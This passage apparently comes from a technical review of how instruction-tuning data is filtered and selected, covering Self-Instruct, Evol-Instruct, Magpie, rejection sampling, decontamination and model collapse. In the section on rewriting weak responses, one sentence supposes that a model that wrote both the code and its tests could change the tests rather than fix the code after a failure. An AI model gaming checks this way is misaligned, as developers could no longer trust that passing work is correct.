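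But a lower loss on the target examples didn't always bring a better test score. In the nearest band, a small embedding model beat LESS on four of the five tasks, even though the embedding model had a much higher loss. When Nayak and colleagues switched to a newer pool, Dolci Instruct, RDS+ and the embedding model matched or beat LESS on the tests. In some settings, even the best selection didn't improve on the untuned model.

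Random selection often did worse than the targeted methods with small training sets, but caught up as the sets grew. Nayak and colleagues prove an upper limit on the advantage of targeted selection, whose leading term shrinks in proportion to $B^{-1/d}$, where $B$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the similarity measure. With the 8,192 dimensions that LESS uses, the term falls by less than 0.1% between 500 and 10,000 examples, so the limit helps explain the experiments only if the data actually vary along far fewer dimensions.

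A modified version of RDS+ has also outperformed the original. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) compresses the hidden-state representations before comparing them. With 70,000 examples selected from a pool of 2 million, the best version beat RDS+ by 1.36 points and training on the full pool by 0.71. With 100,000 examples, the margins were 1.54 and 0.61 points.

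Difficulty scores have done no better in recent tests than in earlier ones. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, random samples often did better than difficult ones, and which of the five difficulty scores worked best depended on the question set.

The best evidence for selection on a large general pool comes from methods that combine quality with coverage, such as MIG. Cui and colleagues report that H-MSAE, another such method, beat both random selection and the full Tulu 3 pool at all three model sizes they tried, and they repeated the training with three random seeds. But H-MSAE's lead over other selection methods was larger on tests scored by a judge than on tests with fixed answers, so length or style may explain some of that lead.

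Simple grading can still help on a flawed pool. In *The Harder The Better* (2025), selecting 5% of Alpaca by AlpaGasus-style grades worked better than selecting 5% at random, although the random 5% also beat the full set at every model size.

Developers can also combine selection with random choice. *Train on Validation (ToV)* makes half of the training set random, which helped in three of its five instruction-tuning experiments. The method's scores estimate how much an example would help when added to random data, so they are more reliable when much of the training set is random.

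## What filtering do synthetic data pipelines already do?

Synthetic data has usually been filtered several times by the pipeline that produced it before anyone tries a selection method on it. Pipelines discard poor instructions, choose among several responses, check answers, and remove duplicates and benchmark questions. Developers have rarely measured how much each step helps. In the few tests they have published, some filters brought modest gains according to model judges, and one strict filter lowered scores because it removed too many hard requests.

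### One example from start to finish

A model given the same request many times tends to repeat itself. To get varied problems, *Tulu 3* (2024), an open tuning recipe, added a persona to each request, drawn from a collection of about 250,000. In an invented example, a model given a beekeeper persona and asked for a math problem might write: "A beekeeper collects 18 kilograms of honey from each of 12 hives, keeps 16 kilograms and sells the rest in half-kilogram jars. How many jars does she need?"

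Some pipelines screen instructions before answering them, because responses take much longer to generate. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) took 1.55 hours to generate three million instructions and 50 hours to generate the responses. Screening rules can be simple. *SeRL* (2025) discards instructions with fewer than 3 words or more than 150, and any that contain words such as "image", "map" or "plot", which often refer to things a text-only model can't handle. The word rule would also discard some instructions the model can handle, such as a request to summarize the plot of a novel.

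The beekeeper problem passes, so the pipeline samples several responses and keeps only the best, a step called rejection sampling. Here are four invented responses with their scores from a reward model:

| Response | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1.8 |
| B | 400 | 2.4 |
| C | 432, because it ignores the honey she keeps | 2.9 |
| D | 100, because it halves 200 instead of doubling it | 0.3 |

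The pipeline would keep C, a clear explanation of a wrong answer, if it selected by reward alone. There is no answer key because a model wrote the problem, but the pipeline can take a vote among the responses and treat the most common answer as correct. That rules out C and D, and the pipeline keeps B, which has the higher reward of the remaining two. The most common answer can still be wrong, especially on hard problems. *SeRL* uses the same kind of vote to estimate difficulty, and discards an instruction if too many or too few of its responses agree.

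Next, the pipeline removes near-duplicates. For Llama 3, Meta grouped similar conversations, sorted each group by quality score times difficulty score, and dropped any conversation that closely resembled one it had already kept. DEITA uses much the same rule.

The last step is to remove benchmark questions, since a model trained on a test will get a misleading score. *Tulu 3* counts a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens fall within eight-token runs that also appear in a single training prompt. The developers removed 11.3% of the examples in one public set of mathematics problems because they overlapped with the MATH benchmark. Changing the numbers in a problem can hide a match, so *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a paper on a recent open model, masks digits when checking for exact copies. A paraphrase could escape both checks. The *Tulu 3* developers tried to catch paraphrases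 by comparing embeddings, but found it hard to tell them from questions merely on similar subjects.

### Rejection sampling and hard problems

If a model answers a problem correctly with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ independent responses is correct is

$$
1 - (1-p)^K
$$

Suppose a pipeline starts with 1,000 easy problems that the model gets right 60% of the time and 1,000 hard ones that it gets right 5% of the time. If the pipeline samples four responses per problem and checks answers perfectly, it finds a correct response for about 974 of the easy problems but only 185 of the hard ones. The share of easy problems rises from half of the pool to 84% of the training set. Sampling 16 responses per problem takes four times as much compute and finds correct responses for nearly all the easy problems and about 560 of the hard ones, which lowers the easy share to 64%.

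A pipeline that keeps the highest-reward response to each problem retains every problem but accepts some wrong answers. With four responses per problem, about 815 of the 1,000 hard problems have no correct response. Meta selected much of Llama 3's tuning data this way, typically sampling 10 to 30 responses per prompt and keeping the one its reward model scored highest. *Olmo 3* used up to 16 responses per problem for one of its sets of Python problems and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1, so the check depends on the quality of those tests.

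### Self-Instruct and its word-overlap rule

*Self-Instruct* (2022) introduced the pipeline that Alpaca later copied. Its designers wrote 175 tasks and used them to prompt GPT-3, a base model, to write more. Every prompt contained eight example instructions, six written by people and two that the model had generated earlier. The model then wrote an input and a response for each new instruction.

A new instruction entered the pool only if its word overlap with every existing instruction was below 0.7. The measure, ROUGE-L, is

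$$
\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\,\ell}{m+n}
$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two instructions in words and $\ell$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a story about the sea" have six words each and share five, so they score 10/12, or 0.83, and the rule rejects whichever came second. "Compose verses on the ocean" shares only "the" with the first request and scores 0.18, so it passes although it asks for the same thing.

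The rule is also wasteful, discarding about half of the instructions a model generates, according to *SeDi-Instruct* (2025). That paper raises the limit to 0.85, which would let in both the poem and the story. It groups similar instructions and spreads them across training batches to make up for the extra repetition. *SeRL* still uses the original limit of 0.7.

Self-Instruct's other filters removed instructions of unsuitable length, requests involving images, exact copies, responses that merely repeated the input, and identical inputs with different responses. About 52,000 instructions remained. One of the designers then checked 200 random examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the response was acceptable in only 58%, and the whole example was valid in 54%. The filters mostly checked the form of the text, so they could not detect plausible wrong answers. These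 errors may help explain why tuning LLaMA on this data lowered its MMLU score so much.

*Self-Instruct* tested how the amount of data and the quality of the responses affected the tuned model, but it didn't test the filters. Human ratings of the model improved little beyond 16,000 instructions.

### Evol-Instruct and its failed rewrites

Self-Instruct's requests were mostly short and easy. Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), has ChatGPT make existing requests harder. The pipeline starts from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and picks one of six rewriting prompts at random for each. Five make the request more demanding, much like the rewrites behind DEITA's complexity scorer, and the sixth produces a new, rarer request in the same field. The prompt for adding a constraint allows only 10 to 20 extra words, so difficulty rises gradually over four rounds.

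Some rewrites fail, and the pipeline discards a rewrite in any of these cases:

- ChatGPT judges that it asks for the same thing as the original.
- The response contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which often means that the model couldn't answer.
- The response has only punctuation and very common words.
- The rewrite copies phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

The original instruction then goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round. These rules take little compute, but the second would discard a good short condolence note. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) adds rules about how the response begins and ends. A response that starts with "Sure" and ends with a question mark suggests that the new request is missing something, and "please provide" suggests that the rewrite lost part of the original.

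The rules probably removed few examples. If every rewrite had succeeded, four rounds of 52,000 would have produced 208,000 rewrites, or 260,000 examples including the original instructions. The final set had about 250,000, so the pipeline discarded roughly 5% of the rewrites. *WizardLM* compares the finished dataset with others but doesn't test the pipeline without this filter.

### Magpie and its comparison of filters

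Magpie generates instruction data without starting examples. Xu and colleagues gave a tuned chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn. Since the model still works by continuing text, it wrote a plausible user request. They then gave it that request in the usual format and collected its response. Llama 3 8B Instruct produced three million pairs this way at about $0.12 per thousand, and the 70-billion-parameter version produced one million at about $1.10 per thousand.

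Users can filter these pairs by eight measures. The first four are instruction length, response length, task type, and distance to the most similar instruction. Llama 3 8B Instruct rates the instruction's quality and difficulty, and a reward model scores the response. The eighth measure is the response's score minus the score of the untuned base model's answer to the same instruction. If the difference is negative, the base model's answer already scores higher than the response it would be trained on.

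Xu and colleagues tried six combinations of filters on the larger model's data and tuned Llama 3 8B on each selection. Five of the six appear below with two unfiltered sets. All of the filters also removed repeated instructions. Scores are win rates in percent.

| Selection | Examples | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First examples generated, unfiltered | 300,000 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 15.9 |
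| Everything, unfiltered | 1,000,000 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 16.7 |
| At least average quality, minimum reward, longest responses | 300,000 | 25.1 | 29.5 | 18.9 |
| Good quality, not very easy, minimum reward, longest responses | 300,000 | 25.2 | 26.5 | 18.9 |
| The same without the length rule | 338,000 | 24.9 | 25.1 | 18.4 |
| Good quality, not very easy, better than the base model, longest responses | 300,000 | 24.2 | 25.3 | 17.9 |
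| Half easy and half harder, minimum reward, longest responses | 200,000 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 17.9 |

No combination was best on every measure. The length-controlled scores of the filtered sets differ by only two points, and each has a margin of error of more than a point, so the experiment can't establish which filter is best. The two selections that differ only in the length rule have almost the same length-controlled score.

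Filtering itself seems to have helped, but probably by less than the table suggests. The first filtered set beat the unfiltered set of the same size by 7.3 points on the uncorrected win rate and by 3.4 points after correction for length. A filtered set of 100,000 had a higher uncorrected win rate than the 300,000 unfiltered examples (24.5 to 22.2) but a lower corrected one (20.5 to 21.7), as one would expect from a filter that favours long responses. The unfiltered set also wasn't a random sample. The pipeline made later batches with settings that produce more varied and difficult instructions, so the first 300,000 may be less diverse than the pool the filters chose from.

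With the smaller model's data, filtering raised the corrected win rate by only 0.7 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score from 15.8 to 14.9. All of these scores come from model judges. Xu and colleagues ran mathematics and knowledge tests on models trained on the filtered sets, but not on models trained on the unfiltered ones.

### What developers disclose

Developers of large open models describe their filters in some detail but have published few tests of them. The table covers Llama 3 and four other recipes, including two from 2026, *Step 3.5 Flash* and *Ruyi2 Technical Report*.

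| Recipe | Filters used | What the developers tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Rules on tone, such as too many apologies or exclamation marks; quality and difficulty scores; code tests; near-duplicate removal | A strict filter for code, which lowered benchmark scores |
| *Tulu 3* | Removal of empty responses and mentions of AI developers; benchmark matching | Benchmark matching, which lowered scores slightly; whole datasets |
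| *Olmo 3* | Answer checks; rules on repetition, unfinished responses and unclear licences; a topic filter; benchmark matching | The effect of filtering, with informal questions; whole datasets |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Rules on endless repetition, harmful content and personal information; a model that detects unnatural mixing of languages; benchmark matching | No single filter, in its account of the data |
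| *Ruyi2 Technical Report* | Rules; quality scores from a model; benchmark matching | No single filter, in its account of the data |

Most published tests concern whole datasets. Removing the persona-written data from *Tulu 3* lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 60.1 to 58.6 and its IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6. Such a test helps a developer decide which sources to include, but not which examples to drop from each source.

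Testing every filter this way would be expensive, and the results could be hard to interpret. *Tulu 3* reports repeating the same training with different random seeds. The smaller model's average stayed between 59.8 and 60.1, but the 70-billion-parameter model's ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 over three runs, so a one-point gain from a filter would be easy to miss at the larger size. Leaked questions can also raise scores without making a model more capable, so the small drop after benchmark matching isn't evidence against that filter.

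Some filters target problems that benchmarks don't measure. Before training the larger reasoning version of *Olmo 3*, the developers removed responses in which the model identified itself as another model, along with irrelevant requests, such as requests to generate a photo. This cut the set by 0.6%, from 2,268,468 examples to 2,253,916. Removing so little is unlikely to change a mathematics score, but it may stop the model from introducing itself by the wrong name. The developers tested their filtering on questions they had written themselves, and report that the topic filter improved the model's behaviour.

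The 2026 recipes mostly combine existing steps. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* describes adding constraints to simple instructions to make them harder, as Evol-Instruct did, and then scoring the results with a model. *Step 3.5 Flash* ends up with 871,000 examples and 7.23 billion tokens, or about 8,300 tokens per example. Wrongly dropping an example therefore wastes far more generated text than it did with Alpaca's short answers. The grader in *FineInstructions* gives its top score only to responses with nothing extraneous, vague or repetitive, which may counteract graders' usual preference for longer responses.

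### Rewriting weak responses

Discarding a pair because its response is poor also discards the instruction, which may be good. *CoachLM* (2023) raises this objection to AlpaGasus, which dropped most of Alpaca's coding examples, and proposes revising weak pairs instead to keep the dataset's range of tasks.

*Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) combines the two approaches. Its method estimates the base model's confidence in each response, drops low-confidence pairs, and tunes the model on the rest. The tuned model then answers the prompts, and each new response replaces the original if the estimated confidence that it is better is high. A developer can repeat the cycle with the improved data.

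Meta compared discarding and rewriting low-scoring responses when preparing coding data for Llama 3. An earlier version of the model could give each response one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta at first kept only responses with both points. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because this removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts. Meta then revised responses to some of the hardest prompts until they met the same standard, and reports that this gave the best results. It published no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the loss of hard prompts is expected from the arithmetic of rejection sampling.

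In another part of the pipeline, Meta showed the model the error messages from failed code and asked it to try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. Passing is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because the model also wrote the tests and could change them instead of the code after a failure.

The source of the new response also matters. *Self-Instruct* replaced all of GPT-3's responses with ones from the best general-purpose model then available, and the tuned model did 10% better in human ratings. But Meta found that training its largest model on code the model had written didn't help, and could even make it worse, until the pipeline added the results of running the code.

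Rewriting can also make a response worse. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), GPT-4o-mini chose the rewritten response over the original for about 5,000 of more than 8,000 pairs. A model tuned on 4,000 of those 5,000 had a length-controlled win rate of 42.6%, slightly lower than a model tuned on the full set, so some of the rejected rewrites may still have been useful.

A weak response can even be useful without revision. *Olmo 3* found that further instruction tuning on responses from Qwen3 32B made its already tuned reasoning model worse, but training the model to prefer those responses over even weaker ones improved it.

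## Does filtering still help when the data are synthetic?

A filter can still help when a model wrote the data. It tends to help most on pools with many bad examples, and much less on pools that a careful pipeline has already cleaned. It is harder to say whether filters help less on synthetic data than on human-written data, because no study of instruction tuning appears to have tested the same filter on matched pools of the two, with a random baseline for both.

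### Persistence and additivity

A filter persists if it still beats a random sample of the same size when the pool is synthetic. It is additive if it gains as much on synthetic data as on human-written data. These invented test scores show how a filter can do one without the other:

| Data | Random sample | Filtered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 50 | 56 | +6 |
| Synthetic | 58 | 60 | +2 |

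This filter's benefit persists on synthetic data, but it isn't additive, because the filter adds only 2 points there, compared with 6 on human-written data. An additive filter would have raised the synthetic score to 64. A developer with a synthetic pool mainly needs to know whether the benefit persists, but anyone who expects a published gain on human-written data to carry over in full is assuming that it is additive.

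Comparing filtered synthetic data with unfiltered human-written data doesn't answer either question. The gap between them in the table is 10 points, but 8 of those points come from changing the source.

### Why the gain might shrink

A simple model shows one reason to expect smaller gains. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that quality in a pool follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and that a filter's scores have a correlation of $r$ with true quality. Keeping the top 10% by score then raises average quality by

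$$
\Delta = 1.755 \times r \times s
$$

The constant is the distance, in standard deviations, from the mean of a normal distribution to the mean of its top tenth. With $r = 0.5$, the gain is 0.88 when $s = 1$ but only 0.35 when $s = 0.4$. A human-written pool might have the wider spread because many people with different skills wrote it, while a single teacher model tends to answer similarly each time.

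The gain could shrink further, because $r$ may fall below 0.5. If a judge's errors stay the same size, it will have more trouble ranking responses that are close in quality. With an error standard deviation of 1.73, which gives $r = 0.5$ in the wide pool, $r$ is only 0.23 in the narrow pool and the gain is 0.16.

How much a filter adds also depends on earlier filtering. Suppose one filter with $r = 0.5$ has already kept the top 10% of the wide pool, and a second, equally accurate filter keeps the top 10% of the remainder. If the two filters' errors are unrelated, the second adds about 0.71. If their errors are identical, the second only applies a stricter threshold to the same scores and adds 0.46. Many examples passed the first filter because it overrated them, and a filter with the same errors will overrate them again. Two model judges that both favor long, well-formatted answers are probably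 close to this second case. Running the code in a response is a more independent check.

In this example, the first filter is so weak that it reduces the spread of true quality only from 1 to 0.89. Earlier filtering alone is therefore unlikely to produce a spread as low as 0.4. The teacher's responses would have to be fairly uniform to begin with.

Quality in real pools isn't normally distributed. Many synthetic pools probably consist mostly of acceptable responses with some clear failures, so the share of failures limits how much a filter can help. In a sample of Self-Instruct's data, one of its designers judged 58% of the responses acceptable, so a perfect filter could have raised that share by 42 points. In a pool where 95% are acceptable, it could raise the share by only 5 points. The model also ignores variety, so a thousand copies of one good example would rate as highly as a varied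 set of equally good ones.

When generation is cheap, a developer can partly make up for a small spread by generating more examples and keeping a smaller share. Keeping the top 1% instead of the top 10% raises the constant from 1.755 to 2.665. But this requires generating and scoring ten times as many examples for a training set of the same size, and scoring can cost more than generating. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that generating their conversations about helpfulness cost $15.56. Having a judge pick the better of two final responses in 105,882 of them cost $1,052.67. The judge voted 32 times on each pair, but one vote per pair would still have cost about twice as much as generation.

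### Model-written responses are more uniform in style

There is some evidence that model-written responses vary less in style than human ones, but not that they vary less in quality. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) compared human answers to 944 programming questions from Stack Exchange with answers from three chat models. They tuned CodeLlama 7B on each set of answers and ran the programs it wrote in four languages. GPT-4 graded 100 sampled examples from each set.

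| Who wrote the responses | Spread in vocabulary variety | Helpfulness | Correctness | Programs that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.2 | 3.29 | 3.70 | 26.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 3.32 | 3.45 | 31.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.5 | 3.18 | 2.71 | 30.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.9 | 1.85 | 1.70 | 26.4 |

The GPT-3.5 answers got about the same grades as the human ones but trained a better model. The answers from Llama 2 70B also trained a better model than the human ones, although GPT-4 graded them about a point lower for correctness. The researchers attribute this to consistent style, by which they mean both the form of the writing and how predictable its content is. Consistent style was not enough when the answers were much worse, since those from Llama 2 13B trained a model no better than the human answers did.

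If consistent style does help, that is another reason to doubt that the gains from filtering and synthetic data are additive. A filter that favours one style could help on human-written data by removing the other styles, but data from a single teacher model would already be consistent. The *SCAR* experiment doesn't prove that consistency helps, because answers from chat models may differ from Stack Exchange answers in other useful ways, such as how fully they explain the code.

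### Generated instructions for human-written text

Filters have helped on synthetic data since AlpaGasus, but Alpaca had so many flaws that this early success says little about cleaner pools.

Instruction backtranslation is a useful test because Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured both the filter's accuracy and how its effect changed with the amount of data. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, they started with 3,200 human-written examples from OpenAssistant and used them to train a LLaMA model to predict the instruction from the response. They then had the model write instructions for 502,133 passages from web pages. For a passage on the history of diamond cuts, for example, it wrote an instruction to list the most popular cuts of the Art Deco era.

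Many of these pairs were poor, because the passage wasn't a good answer to anything or the instruction didn't fit it. To filter them, the researchers trained a second model on the same 3,200 examples, this time to answer instructions, and prompted it to grade every pair on a five-point scale. They tuned a new model on the best pairs and the original examples, then used it to grade the pairs again. The final selection had 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the pool.

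The researchers tuned LLaMA 7B on sets of different sizes and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of text-davinci-003. The win rate rose steadily as the training set grew when the pairs were filtered, but didn't improve when they were unfiltered. Longer responses probably don't explain the gain, since the selected ones averaged 1,663 characters and the whole pool averaged 1,722. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) builds on this method and describes filtering as critical, especially with larger amounts of data.

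The filter worked even though it was often wrong. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs, of which 20% were good, and compared three graders on them:

| Grader | Share of selected pairs that were good | Share of good pairs selected | Win rate after training on 100 selected pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 44% | 9% | 35.7 |
| Second round | 52% | 44% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 41.0 |

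Each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the differences between graders could be due to chance. The other columns are more informative. The second-round grader selected 44% of the good pairs and about 10% of the bad ones, which raised the share of good pairs from 20% to 52%. If it made errors at the same rates on a pool that was already 90% good, it would raise the share to 97.5%, a gain of 7.5 points instead of 32.

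This is strong evidence that filtering helps on a noisy pool with generated instructions, but people wrote the responses, and that web text probably varied far more in quality than one chatbot's answers would. The filtered pairs on their own also did no better than the same number of OpenAssistant examples, though combining the two sets brought a large improvement.

Fully synthetic data can also stop helping as the set grows, even after ordinary filtering. Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models on conversations written by an 8-billion-parameter model, first with supervised tuning and then with preference training. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars' worth of data. At the largest synthetic budget, $1,000, the win rate of one of the three, Olmo 3 7B, fell from 87.6% to 79.4%. The researchers suspect that more data from the same generator and judge added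 less and less new information. They didn't test whether a stricter filter would have prevented the decline.

### Pools that a pipeline has already cleaned

Most developers now start with much better data than Alpaca. The best evidence that filtering still helps on such data comes from methods that select for both quality and coverage, such as MIG on the Tulu 3 pool, where models wrote most of the responses. Methods that score examples one at a time have mostly done no better than random selection.

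*Fixing It in Post*, by Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, shows that a filter can make little difference to data of this kind. The researchers combined two large tuning mixes, Tulu 3 and SmolTalk, whose developers had already removed duplicates and low-quality examples. Llama 3.3 70B graded the instructions and the multi-turn conversations, and a reward model graded the single-turn responses. In both mixes, more than 80% of the instructions were rated good or excellent and only about 10% poor or very poor.

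The researchers first tested their filter on a sample of about 100,000 examples from each mix. They kept examples with excellent instructions and high-scoring responses, which left about 80,000 from the two samples combined. Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on this selection averaged 48.33 over 14 benchmarks, above the 48.07 it averaged with the unfiltered Tulu sample but below the 48.88 with the unfiltered SmolTalk sample.

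One likely reason is that the filter changed the mix of tasks. Requests for information made up 25% of the Tulu sample and 20% of the SmolTalk sample, but only 12% of the selection. The researchers then added about 3,000 examples with slightly lower grades from the tasks whose share had fallen most. The average score rose by 0.22 points, which is too small a change to show that the addition helped. At 48.55, it was still below the SmolTalk sample's score.

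They then applied the revised filter to the full mixes to produce TuluTalk. An important comparison is with the two mixes simply joined together, since that is the pool TuluTalk came from:

| Tuning set | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | SmolLM2 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 939,000 | 50.32 | 35.16 |
| SmolTalk | 1,040,000 | 51.38 | 35.49 |
| Both, unfiltered | 1,979,000 | 50.74 | 35.73 |
| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 51.62 | 35.89 |

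TuluTalk beat the joined mixes by 0.88 points with the larger model and 0.16 with the smaller one, using about 41% of the examples. This saves training computation, but it isn't evidence that filtering still helps on synthetic data, because there was no random sample of 808,000 examples for comparison. SmolTalk alone also beat the joined mixes with Llama, so using less Tulu data might explain part of the gain, even without grading individual examples. With Llama, TuluTalk scored about 3 points higher than the joined mixes on ARC, a set of science questions, but 2 points lower on grade-school mathematics.

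The choice of judge also mattered. On samples of 30,000 examples, Qwen2 72B rated far more of the instructions excellent than Llama did. If a judge gives most examples its top grade, a filter based on it would have to choose among them almost at random.

Filters designed for the typical mistakes of synthetic data may do better than general graders. *QAQ* (2026) scores how much an answer helps a model predict the question, the reverse of what IFD measures. A very low score suggests that the answer doesn't fit the question, and a very high one suggests that the answer mostly repeats or paraphrases it. The method also favours examples that a strong model and a weak model score differently. A model trained on a quarter of a synthetic programming dataset, selected this way, did as well as one trained on the whole dataset. As with TuluTalk, this shows that less data can be enough, but a random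 quarter might have done nearly as well.

A filter can also improve by using information that earlier steps ignored. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) has a model reason step by step while writing a new problem and record its answer. The filter compares this answer with fresh attempts at the problem. Average performance was 57.2%, compared with 55.1% for a filter that only checked whether the fresh attempts agreed with each other. This comparison shows that the choice of filter still matters on synthetic data, but not how much either filter gained over random selection.

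### Model collapse and imperfect filters

Model collapse is a loss of performance caused by training on model-generated data, especially when each new model learns from the last one's output. Cases that one model seldom produces become even rarer in the next model's training data, and errors can accumulate. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue that filtering can prevent collapse even when the filter makes many mistakes. They count a model as collapsed if it does worse than the one that generated its data. Some other researchers have concluded that developers should avoid synthetic data altogether.

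Their theory covers a simple task with two possible labels. The generator gives the wrong label with probability $p$. A filter keeps a correct example with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if $p$ is below

$$
p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}
$$

and gets everything wrong if $p$ is above it. This threshold has a simple meaning. After filtering, the shares of correct and wrong labels are in proportion to $(1-p)\phi$ and $p\psi$, and $p$ is below $p_\star$ exactly when the first is larger. So the filter only has to leave correct labels in the majority, because with enough data the errors average out.

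Without a filter, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are equal and the threshold is 0.5. The second-round grader from the backtranslation experiment kept 44% of good pairs and 10% of bad ones, which would give a threshold of about 0.81, just high enough for a pool in which 80% of the labels were wrong. This is only an analogy, because a poor instruction isn't the same as a wrong label and no real training set is unlimited.

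With limited data, the cutoff is less sharp. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, a perfect filter made synthetic data as useful as data with true labels. With a weaker filter, training on about 10,000 selected examples sometimes worked better than training on more, so the best size for a filtered set can depend on how good the filter is.

They also tested the idea on a harder task, predicting the eigenvalues of small matrices, which a computer can calculate exactly. A transformer trained on 200,000 true examples got 20.2% of its predictions within 1% of the right answer. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the model's own probabilities didn't reliably identify a right one. The candidate with the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time.

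The researchers then trained new transformers on the first model's predictions. Even with 10 million unfiltered examples, the new models did worse than the first model. Keeping only correct predictions nearly doubled accuracy. Filters that also kept some wrong predictions helped less, but the new models began to beat the first model at a $p_\star$ of about 0.65, where the filter kept 54% of the wrong predictions.

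This result is encouraging for weak filters, but it doesn't match the simple theory. If the generator is right 20.2% of the time, such a filter leaves a training set with only about a third of its predictions correct, so under the theory the new model should have failed. Perhaps many of the wrong predictions were close enough to correct to be useful for training, which the two-label theory can't represent.

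Their last experiment is the closest to instruction tuning, and it includes a random baseline. They tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. They selected 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the generated summaries in one of four ways and tuned Llama 2 on those.

| How they chose the summaries | Result |
|---|---|
| Most word overlap with the human summary | Better than the generator at every size; the best 12.5% also beat training on all the human summaries |
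| Lowest perplexity under Llama 2, which wrote them | Better than the generator |
| Lowest perplexity under Llama 3, a better summarizer | About the same as random |
| At random | Worse than the generator with 12.5%; nearly equal to it with more |

Most developers can't use the first method, since anyone who has the human summaries could train on them directly, but it shows how much a very accurate filter could gain. The Llama 3 result shows that a model that writes better responses doesn't necessarily pick better training examples. In the simple model, $r$ depends on how well a filter's scores track quality in this particular pool. Llama 2's own scores worked partly because the generator hadn't trained on the new articles. The final test also measured word overlap, so it may have missed other differences between the summaries.

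*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) describes later evidence that a filtered subset can substantially outperform unfiltered synthetic data, and sometimes the full human-written dataset. This supports persistence, but outperforming the human data is not evidence of additivity because those data were unfiltered.

Collapse is also less of a risk in ordinary instruction tuning than these experiments might suggest. Developers usually train a student once on responses from a stronger teacher, which Feng and colleagues list as a case where synthetic data often helps. Their results matter most when a model is trained on its own output.

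### Comparing gains on human-written and synthetic pools

A few studies tried one filter on both kinds of data, though none cleanly tested additivity. In the AlpaGasus experiments, Chen and colleagues used the same threshold on Alpaca and on the human-written Dolly set, where it kept 2,996 pairs. Filtering helped on both, but the Dolly comparison had no random sample of the same size, so the two gains can't be compared. *SelectLLM* (2024), which has a model choose instructions before anyone writes the responses, also reports consistent improvements on human-written and synthetic datasets. Because this method doesn't use the responses, its results can't show whether filtering out bad responses helps more on one kind of data than the other.

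The QDIT experiments come closer to testing this, because Bukharin and colleagues included random baselines. The next table shows how much selection by quality alone gained over random selection on their scale, where a score of 2 means winning every comparison.

| Pool | Who wrote the responses | Share kept | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | 6.7% | +0.070 |
| UltraChat | ChatGPT | 0.8% | +0.086 |
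| LMSYS-Chat | Various chatbots | 1.0% | +0.085 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 5.8% | −0.009 |

The gain from filtering was slightly larger on UltraChat than on Dolly, with the same reward model grading both, but the researchers kept a much smaller share of UltraChat. In the simple model, that alone would make the gain about 1.4 times as large if $r$ and $s$ were the same in both pools. The actual ratio was 1.2, which fits a slightly smaller spread in the synthetic pool, but the difference is far too small to rely on. The training sets also differed in size, with 1,000 examples from Dolly and 10,000 from UltraChat. Filtering led to a loss only on Alpaca, but ChatGPT graded that pool instead of the reward model.

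The DEITA results more clearly fit the idea that filtering helps less when the data are already better. Selecting examples with DEITA's quality scorer raised MT-Bench scores by 0.74 points over random selection in the weaker pool, which included human-written examples, but by only 0.35 in the stronger pool, where chatbots wrote the responses. However, the pools differed in quality and difficulty as well as in who wrote them.

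Differences between synthetic pools can be just as large. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) tested several ways of choosing examples from Alpaca and UltraChat. On Alpaca, choosing the longest responses gave twice the win rate of random selection. On UltraChat, which is more diverse, random selection was a strong baseline. Similarly, most of the gain from GPT-2's difficulty scores on Alpaca disappeared on Alpaca-GPT4, where GPT-4 wrote better responses. A developer can therefore learn more about whether filtering will help from a pool's error rate and variety than from whether a person or a model wrote it.

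Human-written data can also be hard to improve by filtering. In experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, models trained on preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments did worse than the untuned base models in all three model families. Restricting the data to relevant topics and filtering it by score didn't bring the results up to those from comparisons made by instructed annotators. The researchers suspect the votes were the problem, since they reward humour and visibility as well as helpfulness. A filter based on such votes would have a low $r$ however widely the comments varied in quality.

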